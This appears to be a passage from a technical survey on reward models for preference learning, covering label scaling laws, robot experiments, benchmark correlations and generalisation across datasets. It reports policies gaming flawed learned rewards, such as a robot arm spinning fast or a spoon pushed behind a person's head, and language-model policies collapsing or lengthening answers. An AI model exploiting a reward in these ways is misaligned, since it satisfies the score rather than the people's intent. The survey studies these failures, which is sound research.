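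Even a correct label is more or less informative depending on which two answers it compares. Developers often draw N answers, ask for the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from such pairs, in a simplified version where the rejected answer is a separate random draw. With unlimited data, an answer's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is to be the best of N than to turn up in a single draw. If there are very many possible answers, the difference between two scores is approximately:

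score of A − score of B = (N − 1) × log(F(A) / F(B))

F is the proportion of answers that are no better than the one in question. The gap in score between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th is 0.59 when N is 2 and 4.1 when N is 8. Larger gaps take fewer labels to detect.

The drawback is that the best answer in a large draw is almost always very good. The best of two answers comes from the worse half 25% of the time, but the best of eight only 0.4% of the time. With a large N, the labels therefore contain almost no comparisons between two poor answers. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are cheap and generating answers is the main cost. They also suggest choosing a source that produces many answers falling between the ones developers most need to tell apart, since this widens the gap between those answers' scores.

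### The square-root-of-log law

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues proposed the formula for data size that Gao and colleagues had not found. In a simplified model, they proved that:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Ignoring constants, the achievable gain grows as the square root of either log M or K, whichever is smaller. The gain is how much the optimised policy's average gold reward exceeds the starting policy's, M is the number of comparisons, and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that developers allow.

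In the model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same bell curve. The starting policy chooses among suitable responses without information about their rewards, so its average reward is the mean of that curve.

The proof sets two separate limits on the gain. One comes from the KL budget. A standard inequality restricts how far the average of any quantity can shift when a distribution changes by a KL divergence of K. Here it implies that, for every positive number t:

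gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

As t rises, the first term falls and the second grows. Their sum is smallest when t is √(2K)/σ, so the gain is at most σ√(2K). If K is 2 and σ is 1, for example, the gain can't exceed 2. This explains why the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments initially rose with the square root of KL divergence.

The labels set the other limit. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about a response that isn't in them, so its expected reward is the mean. At best, the policy can choose the suitable labelled response with the highest reward. The highest of m independent draws from a bell curve is on average no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The 1 in the formula covers the case where the policy chooses an average response because no suitable labelled response is better.

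Aouad and colleagues also prove that developers can get close to this ceiling. The developers pick about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, so 300,000 comparisons are enough to rank 774 responses. The policy draws a random group of suitable responses from this list, as large as the KL budget allows, and uses the highest-ranked one. The list contains far fewer than 2M responses, but the logarithm of √(2M) is half that of 2M, so the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling when M and K are large. If raters make random mistakes, the researchers rank each response by the share of its comparisons that it won. The gain then grows in the same way, although it may be smaller with limited data.

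The ceiling rises very slowly with more labels because it grows with the square root of a logarithm. Suppose σ is 1, every response suits the prompt and the KL budget is not a constraint. The ceiling is then about 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times more labels raise it only about 1.4-fold. Doubling the ceiling means quadrupling log M, or raising M to roughly its fourth power. Starting from 600 comparisons, that would take more than 100 billion comparisons.

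The exact figures depend on p. If one response in a hundred suits the prompt, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 2.3 to 4.2, about 1.8-fold. The ceiling is lower at every number of comparisons, but it rises faster as labels are added.

To test the law, the researchers used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, about a third of them about coding, and had one language model write 600 responses to each. They paired these responses, giving 300 pairs per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these pairs, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 new responses to each of 128 new prompts. They recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy's choices reached at any number of responses.

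The researchers fitted four curves to the results, each with two adjustable numbers. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve accounts for. In the noisy runs, simulated rater mistakes changed about a third of the labels. "Reweighted" means they approximated the result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring responses.

| Proxy and method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
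|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, exact labels, best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels, best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 4 billion, exact labels, reweighted | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results rule out growth in proportion to M or its square root. The close fit also makes it unlikely that there is a threshold like the one Gao and colleagues saw at about 2,000 comparisons. Better pretraining could explain the difference, since the newer proxies may have needed fewer labels to become useful.

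### What the law does and does not establish

The evidence that growth follows the square root of log M is much weaker than the evidence that growth is slow. For the smallest proxy, log M fits almost as well as its square root when the labels are exact, and slightly better when they are noisy. Two such curves that match at 600 and 300,000 comparisons differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, the square root fits better by a statistically significant margin.

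The choice between the two curves matters little in practice. If going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the gold reward by 1 point, going on to 300 million would add another 0.85 points under the square-root version and 1.1 under the plain logarithm.

A larger problem is that the proof leaves out generalisation, because it treats every response's reward as independent. If rewards were independent, the proxies would have gained nothing in the experiment, where every test response was new. They did gain, so they must have learned features that good responses share. The law may still describe how fast they learn those features, but the proof doesn't explain why it would.

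The network that Higuchi and colleagues analysed could score responses that nobody had labelled, because the reward depended on a single hidden direction, so the theoretical ceiling is not a general limit on what labels can achieve. Optimists can reasonably argue that real preferences have some structure of this kind. The experiment suggests that even a reward model that generalises can improve very slowly as labels are added.

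Aouad and colleagues added labels by adding prompts, keeping 300 comparisons for each, so their smallest dataset covered two prompts and their largest covered 1,000. Some of the gain probably came from the greater variety of prompts. Adding hundreds of thousands of comparisons might have helped much less if they all covered the same two prompts, and more if each covered a different prompt.

The experiment also did not test the proxies on the outputs that worry critics most, such as the strange "pls halp" kind of text that a policy can drift towards over thousands of training steps. The same starting policy wrote the training and test responses, and both optimisation methods only selected or reweighted what it had written. The researchers used the gold reward to find the best number of samples for each proxy. Developers without the true reward could easily stop too early or too late. A later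 section covers how to set a KL budget in practice.

Finally, the gold reward was a language model. Gao and colleagues had warned that results from such a setup might not carry over to human labels, because reward models tend to resemble one another. A small language model may learn a large one's preferences more easily than a person's. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work. Wang and colleagues tested their reward models against people's own choices and found no upward trend in performance across 15 million training pairs, although those pairs recorded the votes of a different group of people.

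## Whether accuracy on held-out labels predicts what optimisation will produce

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on held-out labels, because measuring accuracy takes far less work than training a policy and observing its behaviour. Low accuracy is a reliable sign that a reward model will train a policy badly, but high accuracy is much weaker evidence that it will train one well. In experiments with both robots and language models, policies have failed even when trained with reward models that predicted labels well.

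### Three robots with accurate reward models

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports the clearest controlled test, which used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its fingertip to a target. In the feeding task, a robot must bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in the itch-scratching task it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known gold reward, which in Reacher subtracts points for distance from the target and for effort.

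The researchers trained an expert policy on the gold reward, then replaced between 0% and 100% of its moves with random ones to produce attempts ranging from expert to very poor. They paired every attempt with every other and labelled the one with more gold reward as better. Forty attempts gave 780 comparisons, 120 gave 7,140, and 324 gave 52,326. They fitted a small neural network to these labels and trained a new policy on the network's scores for a million steps.

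In the main experiment, the labels contained no mistakes and the reward model could observe everything the gold reward depended on. The table gives the results for the largest dataset, averaged over three runs. The accuracy figures come from 1,770 comparisons among 60 separate attempts.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out labels | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the gold reward |
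|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

A policy can also fail because the training algorithm never finds the behaviour that earns the highest score. To check for this, Tien and colleagues used the learned reward to score both policies. The failing policy scored higher than the successful one in Reacher (45.0 against 3.4), feeding (277 against 124) and itch scratching (16.6 against 10.3). The algorithm had succeeded in raising the learned reward, so the learned reward was at fault. They call this reward misidentification, meaning that a reward model has a low error on held-out labels but produces a poor policy when optimised.

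The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look. If the test attempts were spread evenly over the six levels of randomness, about 85% of the comparisons were between attempts at different levels, and a reward model can get most of those right by detecting crude signs of competence.

### The spinning arm and the misplaced spoon

The Reacher policy folded its arm and spun it very fast. In the labelled attempts, high joint speed was slightly correlated with high reward, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. If that weight were 0.1 points per unit of speed and the labelled attempts had speeds of 0 to 5, speed could add at most half a point, which would rarely change which attempt scored higher. An arm spinning at 200 would earn 20 points for speed. The reward model correctly scored an arm that only folded below one that reached the target, but the labels contained almost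 nothing like the fast spin.

In the feeding task, the reward model learned the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Signed distance is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. A reward that subtracts absolute distance is −10 at 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −10 at 10 centimetres behind it. A reward that subtracts signed distance is −10, 0 and +10 at the same positions. The two rewards are equal in front of the face, where nearly all the labelled attempts took place, but the second keeps rising as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

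The itch-scratching reward had the same flaw and also overweighted the movement of two joints. The robot kept its tool near the itch while turning the last section of its arm in circles. All three policies had moved off distribution, as we would expect from the theorems on error-regret mismatch.

The same result can occur when a reward function isn't learned from comparisons. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) fitted networks directly to the numerical gold reward in simple grid worlds and Atari games. One learned reward closely matched the gold reward in its training environment, but in a changed environment it would have led an agent to an object that destroyed the goal.

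### More data, noisy labels and hidden information

More data clearly helped in the feeding task, where success rose from 6% with 780 comparisons to 44% with 7,140 and 60% with 52,326. In Reacher, success rose only from 4% to 5% and then 10%, and the average gold reward fell from −12 with the middle dataset to −43 with the largest. In itch scratching, success never exceeded about 1%. The largest dataset is also less varied than its size implies, because all 52,326 comparisons involve the same 324 attempts.

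Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy in Reacher. Reacher's gold reward depends only on distance and effort, but the reward model also received joint angles and speeds. The policy did worse the more of these inputs the researchers left in. Removing irrelevant inputs did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model had wrongly used a relevant input, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth.

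Noisy labels harmed the policies more than held-out accuracy indicated. In one test, the simulated rater followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes mislabelled close comparisons. Fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong and accuracy stayed high, but the policies became much worse. Adding more of these labels seemed to make the policies even worse, although the share of wrong labels did not rise. Across the noise experiments, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others that were trained on less data and reached only 98.5%.

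Random label errors cancelled out in the image-classifier experiments, but those classifiers were tested on new images of the same kind as the training images, whereas optimisation moved the robots away from the situations in the labelled attempts. Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the gold reward, on a scale where 0 means equivalent. In the feeding task, the reward learned from noisy labels was slightly closer to the gold reward than the reward learned from perfect labels over the situations in the labelled attempts (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it over the situations that policies reached during training (0.164 against 0.130). The reward learned by a larger network was likewise closer to the gold reward on the labelled situations and further from it on the ones that optimisation reached.

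Hidden information caused the sharpest drop. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded 4% of the time. In the same comparison, a reward model that could observe the food led to 97% success. This is far above the 60% in the main experiment, so results in this task probably depend heavily on details of the set-up. A policy trained on the gold reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

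In the itch-scratching task, larger datasets, larger networks and fewer irrelevant inputs all failed to produce a working policy. Performance improved greatly when the researchers added an input recording whether the robot had just made a proper scratching motion. The network could already have computed this from the positions and forces it received, but it had not learned to. This is somewhat encouraging for optimists, who expect pretraining to supply such concepts before anyone collects labels.

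### How far the robot results reach

The reward models had two small hidden layers and no pretraining, so they had no representation of a mouth or a meal. This is the most serious objection to applying the results to language models, but studies of pretrained reward models described below remove it.

Another objection is that the labels came from a fixed dataset, so nobody could rate the spinning arm poorly once it appeared. Tien and colleagues partly answered this by labelling the latest policy's behaviour and retraining the reward model over 50 rounds. The policies still did badly. A later section covers this remedy.

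The labels were also synthetic, so human misjudgement can't explain the failures. However, people might have chosen more informative comparisons than a simulation that pairs every attempt with every other.

Reward models do not always fail in this setting. In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot must run, a reward model trained on 52,326 comparisons gave the expert policy 816 points and the policy trained on the learned reward only 191. The new policy still ran poorly, but this time because the training algorithm failed to find behaviour that the reward model scored highly. The gold reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input, so the reward was easy to learn.

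*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) reports similar confusion in small grid worlds. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples as the agent moves and settles when it stops, so calm water is a sign of success in attempts that go straight to the goal. Some learned reward functions rewarded calm water wherever the agent stood. Choosing more informative comparisons reduced such failures. On a grid with lava, it raised the average return from 8.7 to 17.7, but the statistical evidence is weak because each method had only five runs.

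### Learned rewards that cannot train a second policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a policy's good behaviour is evidence that the reward model trained alongside it is right. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, they froze the learned reward and used it to train a new policy from scratch.

They collected synthetic labels on the original policy's behaviour as it learned to run in HalfCheetah. They varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of between 1 million and 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. At each setting, they trained ten reward functions, and five new policies on each. When the original policies trained for longer, they earned more gold reward, but the new policies earned less.

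The researchers suggest that the labels caused the problem. A policy that gets more practice soon runs well, so most of its labelled clips show good running. The reward model then gets few examples of how to improve from bad running to good, which a new policy needs to learn. The original policy didn't have this problem because it passed through the bad stages while the reward model was still changing.

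A simpler experiment shows where the errors were. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms joined by a doorway. The original policy usually stayed in the correct room, so few labels covered the other room, and the reward model sometimes gave very high scores to squares there. New policies trained on a single reward model did better than the original in some runs and earned almost nothing in others. When the researchers averaged five reward models, every new policy did at least as well as the original, because the five seldom overrated the same square.

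Both environments are simple, and McKinney and colleagues do not claim that the same remedies would work at a larger scale. Language-model policies also start from a pretrained model rather than from random behaviour, so they may never go through the very poor early behaviour that these rewards scored inaccurately. Still, developers often reuse one reward model to train several policies, and its success with one policy is not good evidence that it will work with the next.

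### Correlations in language models

Four studies have correlated the accuracy of several pretrained reward models with the quality of the resulting policies. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, made ten reward models by reversing different shares of the training labels, then treated each in turn as the gold reward for the other nine. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built a test of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. They compared reward models' scores on this test with policies' scores on separate tasks such as mathematics and programming.

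*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the gold reward rose after one pass of training. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers.

| Study | Reward models | Optimisation | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | best-of-N | 0.75 |
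| Wen and colleagues | 10, in 90 pairings | reinforcement learning | 0.64 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | reinforcement learning | 0.72 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | reinforcement learning | −0.28 on the policy's own outputs, −0.51 on others |
| Lai and colleagues | about 7 | reinforcement learning | 0.22 to 0.38 on three tests |

Accuracy on held-out labels predicts the results of best-of-N sampling well, where a perfectly accurate reward model would always select the best of the N outputs. For reinforcement learning, which changes what the policy produces, the correlations between accuracy and the resulting policy's performance range from fairly strong to negative.

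The scores that Malik and colleagues published for their 17 runs give a correlation of 0.72. This figure is misleading by itself because they deliberately trained three of the reward models on reversed labels. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.72.

The individual runs explain the change of sign. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on the separate tasks. Nine reward models that were well matched to it had benchmark scores from 50 to 69, and all nine produced policies averaging between 59.5 and 60.7. Three others had the highest benchmark scores, from 69 to 73, but their policies averaged only 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues had built those three from a different version of the underlying language model. The same three outperformed all the others at best-of-16.

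Accuracy separated broken reward models from working ones, but did not help to choose among the working ones. Malik and colleagues call accuracy necessary but not sufficient for good training, and they found the same pattern with other benchmarks. Their runs included a KL penalty, and they reported each policy at its best point during training, so a later collapse would not show in the scores.

In Wen and colleagues' experiments, reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced quite different policies, even though the models differed mainly in how many training labels were wrong, which should have made accuracy more predictive. Testing each prompt with more answers made accuracy a better predictor. For reinforcement learning, choosing test pairs in which the better answer was among the best available also helped, presumably because training moves a policy towards such answers.

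Other recent results are also mixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better than those of other benchmarks with the results of both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, found that a higher benchmark score did not always lead to better conversation, and that how easily the reward model could be exploited mattered more. A reward model with 7 billion parameters tended to make its policy's answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable and produced a better policy.

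### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order in which a reward model ranks outputs, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between their scores. A reward model that scores three answers 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 may rank them perfectly, yet training on it will hardly change the policy.

Razin and colleagues prove a version of this using reward variance, which measures how widely a reward model spreads its scores over the outputs a policy is likely to produce. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the gold reward by a given amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. If the variance is a thousand times lower, the bound is ten times higher, however accurate the reward model is. The variance also depends on the policy, so a reward model that works well for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

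To test this, they took a gold reward model and compressed its scores without changing their order. The compressed model was 100% accurate, but over six passes of training it raised the gold reward much more slowly than reward models that were about 65% accurate on the policy's outputs. Including this artificial case helps to explain the negative correlations in the table. The gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy, but these figures are imprecise because they come from only six reward models.

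This finding is about speed, and with longer training the gold reward under the less accurate models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Accuracy still protects against overoptimisation, provided that developers measure it on the policy's own answers. One reward model, trained only on answers from other language models, judged 76% of comparisons between such answers correctly, but only 59% of comparisons between the policy's answers. Another, trained only on the policy's answers, scored 63% on the other models' answers and 66% on the policy's. A standard benchmark would have ranked the first model higher, although it was worse at judging answers from the policy it had to train.

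Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some mistakes even help. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the push towards an answer is:

push = probability of the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose a policy gives an excellent answer worth 1 only 1% of the time, a mediocre answer worth 0.5 30% of the time, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average is 0.16. The push towards an answer is its probability multiplied by how far its score exceeds the average, which is 0.01 × 0.84, or about 0.008, for the excellent answer and 0.3 × 0.34, or 0.102, for the mediocre one. Training therefore favours the mediocre answer at first, and the policy can remain stuck near it for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre answer 0, the push towards it would become slightly negative and only the excellent answer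 would gain.

Shang and colleagues also qualify the theorems of Fluri and colleagues, which assume perfect optimisation. They prove that mistakes on sufficiently rare answers make almost no difference over a limited period of training, because training pushes the model towards an answer in proportion to that answer's probability. But the required rarity grows exponentially with the length of training. In one version of the bound, each extra unit of training time requires the answer to be about 22,000 times rarer, so the guarantee is of little use to developers who train for a long time.

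New accuracy measures based on these ideas give more weight to harmful mistakes. Across three families of language models, they usually predicted policy quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

### Correct choices for the wrong reasons

Lai and colleagues give an example that resembles the feeding robot's mistake. A user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and happens to use a bulleted list, while the other is cold and clinical. A reward model chooses the sympathetic answer, which matches the label, but its stated reason is the list. A policy trained on such choices could learn to write lists instead of sympathetic answers.

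Two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving. With RRM-32B, the learned reward also rose steadily, but the policy's performance on separate tests collapsed. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that missed the point, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

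When Lai and colleagues counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also right, the correlation with policy quality rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. Much of the difference from ordinary accuracy comes from the one collapse, which involved RRM-32B. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy ranked the reward models that worked reasonably well, but it did not predict the collapse, which is the failure developers would most have wanted to predict.

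When the researchers trained Qwen3-14B to match more labels, its accuracy on the same benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct choices with bad reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%. The policy trained with it barely improved, averaging 59.4 instead of 59.1. When they instead rewarded the model only for correct choices with good reasons, its accuracy reached 76.3%, the share with bad reasons fell to 29%, and the policy averaged 61.7.

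Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them. A written reason may also differ from what determined the choice. But the policies' scores on separate tests do not depend on those judgements, and these scores improved when training used more information than the label alone.

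## Whether a reward model carries over to new prompts, domains and raters

Held-out labels usually come from the same collection as the training labels, so a reward model can do well on them and still fail elsewhere. To test for this, researchers train a reward model on one collection of comparisons and measure its accuracy on another. Accuracy usually falls but stays above the 50% that guessing would give. Occasionally it drops below 50%, which means the model scores the worse answer higher more often than not.

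### Four ways a test can differ from the training data

Stiennon and colleagues' summariser, whose raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, can illustrate four kinds of shift:

- New prompts: the reward model has to judge summaries of news articles.
- New styles of response: the posts still come from Reddit, but a different language model wrote the summaries, or someone translated them.
- Harder tasks: the posts are long technical arguments, and the worse summary reads well but gets one step wrong.
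- Raters with other preferences: newspaper editors want formal sentences where Reddit readers liked casual ones.

A reward model should still predict the original raters' judgments when the prompts, style or difficulty change. A change of raters is different because the right answer may change too. Suppose Reddit readers prefer a casual summary and editors do not. A reward model trained on the readers' labels has learned them correctly if it scores the casual summary higher, and more labels from Reddit readers would not help it predict the editors' choices.

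Most studies move a reward model from one public dataset to another, which changes the prompts, answers and raters at once. Separate tests of harder tasks are the least common. The closest to one is Chat-Hard, a part of RewardBench in which the worse answer is easy to mistake for the better one.

### Strong reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) combined a change of dataset with OpenAI's weak-to-strong set-up. They used three datasets of comparisons about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and split each one's training data in half. A weak model with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters learned from the dataset's own labels on one half, then labelled the other half. A strong model with 8 billion parameters learned only from those weak labels. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy of the strong model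 on the dataset's own labels, which they treated as correct.

They tested each model on its own dataset and, without further training, on the other two in the same category. This gave 12 tests on a model's own dataset and 24 on others, across two families of language models, Llama and Qwen. The table shows the accuracy of the strong Llama models on the helpfulness datasets.

| Training labels | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
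|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, weak | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| HelpSteer3, correct | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful, weak | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful, correct | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback, weak | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |
| UltraFeedback, correct | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

On every test, weak labels from the test's own dataset worked better than correct labels from either of the other two datasets. The same was true for the Qwen models.

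Le and colleagues measured how far each strong model fell short of one trained on correct labels from the dataset used for the test. Across all six datasets, models trained on weak labels fell short by 1.01 points on average on their own dataset and by 6.37 points on others. To find out how much of the second figure came from the weak labels, the researchers split it in two:

shortfall on another dataset = loss from changing dataset (5.22) + loss from weak labels (1.15)

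More than four-fifths of the shortfall would therefore have remained even if every training label had been correct. The average also combines two categories with very different losses. Going by the published accuracies, models trained on correct labels lost 8.4 points when they moved between helpfulness datasets but only 2.0 between harmlessness datasets.

The strong models kept their advantage over their weak teachers on other datasets. With the simplest training method, they beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 tests, by an average of 2.4 points, compared with 1.2 points on their own datasets.

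The experiment can't show why accuracy fell because, as Le and colleagues acknowledge, they changed prompts, answers and labelling policies together. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its preferred answers 389, while Anthropic Helpful's average 162 and 56. People labelled both datasets, but GPT-4 judged the answers in UltraFeedback. Some of the 5.22 points may reflect disagreement between raters rather than a failure to generalise.

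A shift can also occur earlier, between the data the weak teacher learned from and the data it has to label. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs, then had it label corrupted ones, covering 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the strong model trained on those labels was less accurate than its weak teacher.

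In a test with preferences, the teachers learned from comparisons about helpfulness and then labelled comparisons about harmlessness. The researchers' remedy is to use several weak teachers and adjust each one's weight during training. They report that this improved preference alignment by 33% over the best alternative.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

The reward models described so far are mostly explicit, which means that a final layer of the network outputs the score. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips this step. It uses the labels to adjust the policy itself, so that preferred answers become more likely and rejected ones less likely, relative to the starting policy. The trained policy then defines an implicit reward:

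implicit reward = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting policy)

Here β is a fixed number. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become ten times more likely, its implicit reward is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. An answer that has become half as likely gets about −0.07. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, left open how well it would generalise outside the training distribution compared with an explicit reward.

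Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two on five kinds of shift. In three, they trained on one dataset and tested on five others. In the fourth, they changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles. In the fifth, they kept the prompts and had newer language models write the answers.

Explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate on the datasets they were trained on, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90%. Across the five settings with distribution shift, the implicit model was 3% less accurate on average and 7% at most.

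Those two figures compare the two kinds of model with each other and do not measure how much accuracy either kind loses on new datasets. When the explicit models moved to other datasets, their accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points, about 10 on average. This drop exaggerates the failure to transfer, because some datasets are harder to predict even for a model trained on them. Le and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing each model with one trained on the test dataset.

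Later work found that whether implicit or explicit reward models generalise better depends on the shift. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue that implicit models rely too heavily on exact wording. A policy's probabilities for the next word must add up to 1, so making "yes" more likely leaves less probability for "certainly". Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of an answer that means the same as a preferred one. An explicit model scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which may be similar for both wordings.

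Researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on answers to statements that a language model could agree or disagree with. They wrote four answers that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained the models to score agreement higher. Both kinds of model were 100% accurate on those answers. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate, which means they scored disagreement higher almost every time.

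With realistic data, the differences were smaller, and explicit models did not always do better. The table gives average accuracies for reward models built on six language models.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
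| Mathematics | New examples of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in another style | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

After training on chat, the implicit models did better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code, which qualifies Lin and colleagues' conclusion. After training on mathematics, neither kind did noticeably better than guessing on chat and code, despite 97% accuracy on held-out labels.

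Razin and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that implicit models do badly because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. In one experiment, the models had to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate but could not produce a single valid route.

### Changing the training instead of adding labels

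If a reward model fails on new data because training has damaged what it learned in pretraining, a different training method might help more than additional labels. The scoring layer that developers add to a language model usually starts with random settings. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, point to earlier research in which fitting such a layer distorted the rest of the network. Their remedy is to keep the layer that predicts text and train both layers at once:

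total penalty = (1 − α) × penalty for misjudging comparisons + α × penalty for predicting text badly

The simplest version, which worked best overall, uses the preferred answer in each pair as the text. The network has to keep the internal features it needs for writing while it learns to score. The number α sets the balance between the two objectives.

The researchers trained models with 2 billion parameters on either 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. They tested them on held-out comparisons and on two outside tests with different prompts and answers: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which records people's choices between chatbot answers.

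| Test | Ordinary, 40,000 labels | Ordinary, 400,000 labels | With text penalty, 40,000 labels | With text penalty, 400,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | 68.8% | 72.1% | 71.5% | 73.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 73.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.0% | 73.4% |

On both outside tests, the new method with 40,000 labels did better than ordinary training with 400,000. Freezing the pretrained network and training only a scoring layer did worse on nearly every test, and scored 63.9% on held-out comparisons. Pretraining had supplied useful features, but the network still had to adapt them to the labels.

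The improvement also appeared under optimisation. Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model, then used them for best-of-N selection from up to 405 answers. With a 7-billion-parameter proxy, the average gold reward rose by about 1.5, compared with 0.5 under ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, the gold reward soon began to fall with ordinary proxies but kept rising with the new ones.

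The benefit may shrink as base models improve. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) repeats the comparison on two generations of Google's Gemma model, each with a smaller and a larger training set. With the older model and the smaller set, the text penalty raised the HHH-Alignment score from 61.5% to 76.0%. With the newer model it raised the score only from 82.4% to 85.1%, and with the larger set it slightly lowered the RewardBench average, from 76.4% to 75.8%. Better pretraining also helped more than additional labels did. Under ordinary training, the newer model with the smaller set beat the older model with the larger set, which scored 73.3% on HHH-Alignment.

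Le and colleagues tried a related method, which penalises a reward model when its internal representations drift from those of the pretrained network. It reduced the average shortfall on other datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points and added about 14% to training time in a typical run. Nearly all of the improvement came from reducing the harm from weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. The 5.22 points lost by changing dataset remained, since that figure comes from models trained on correct labels.

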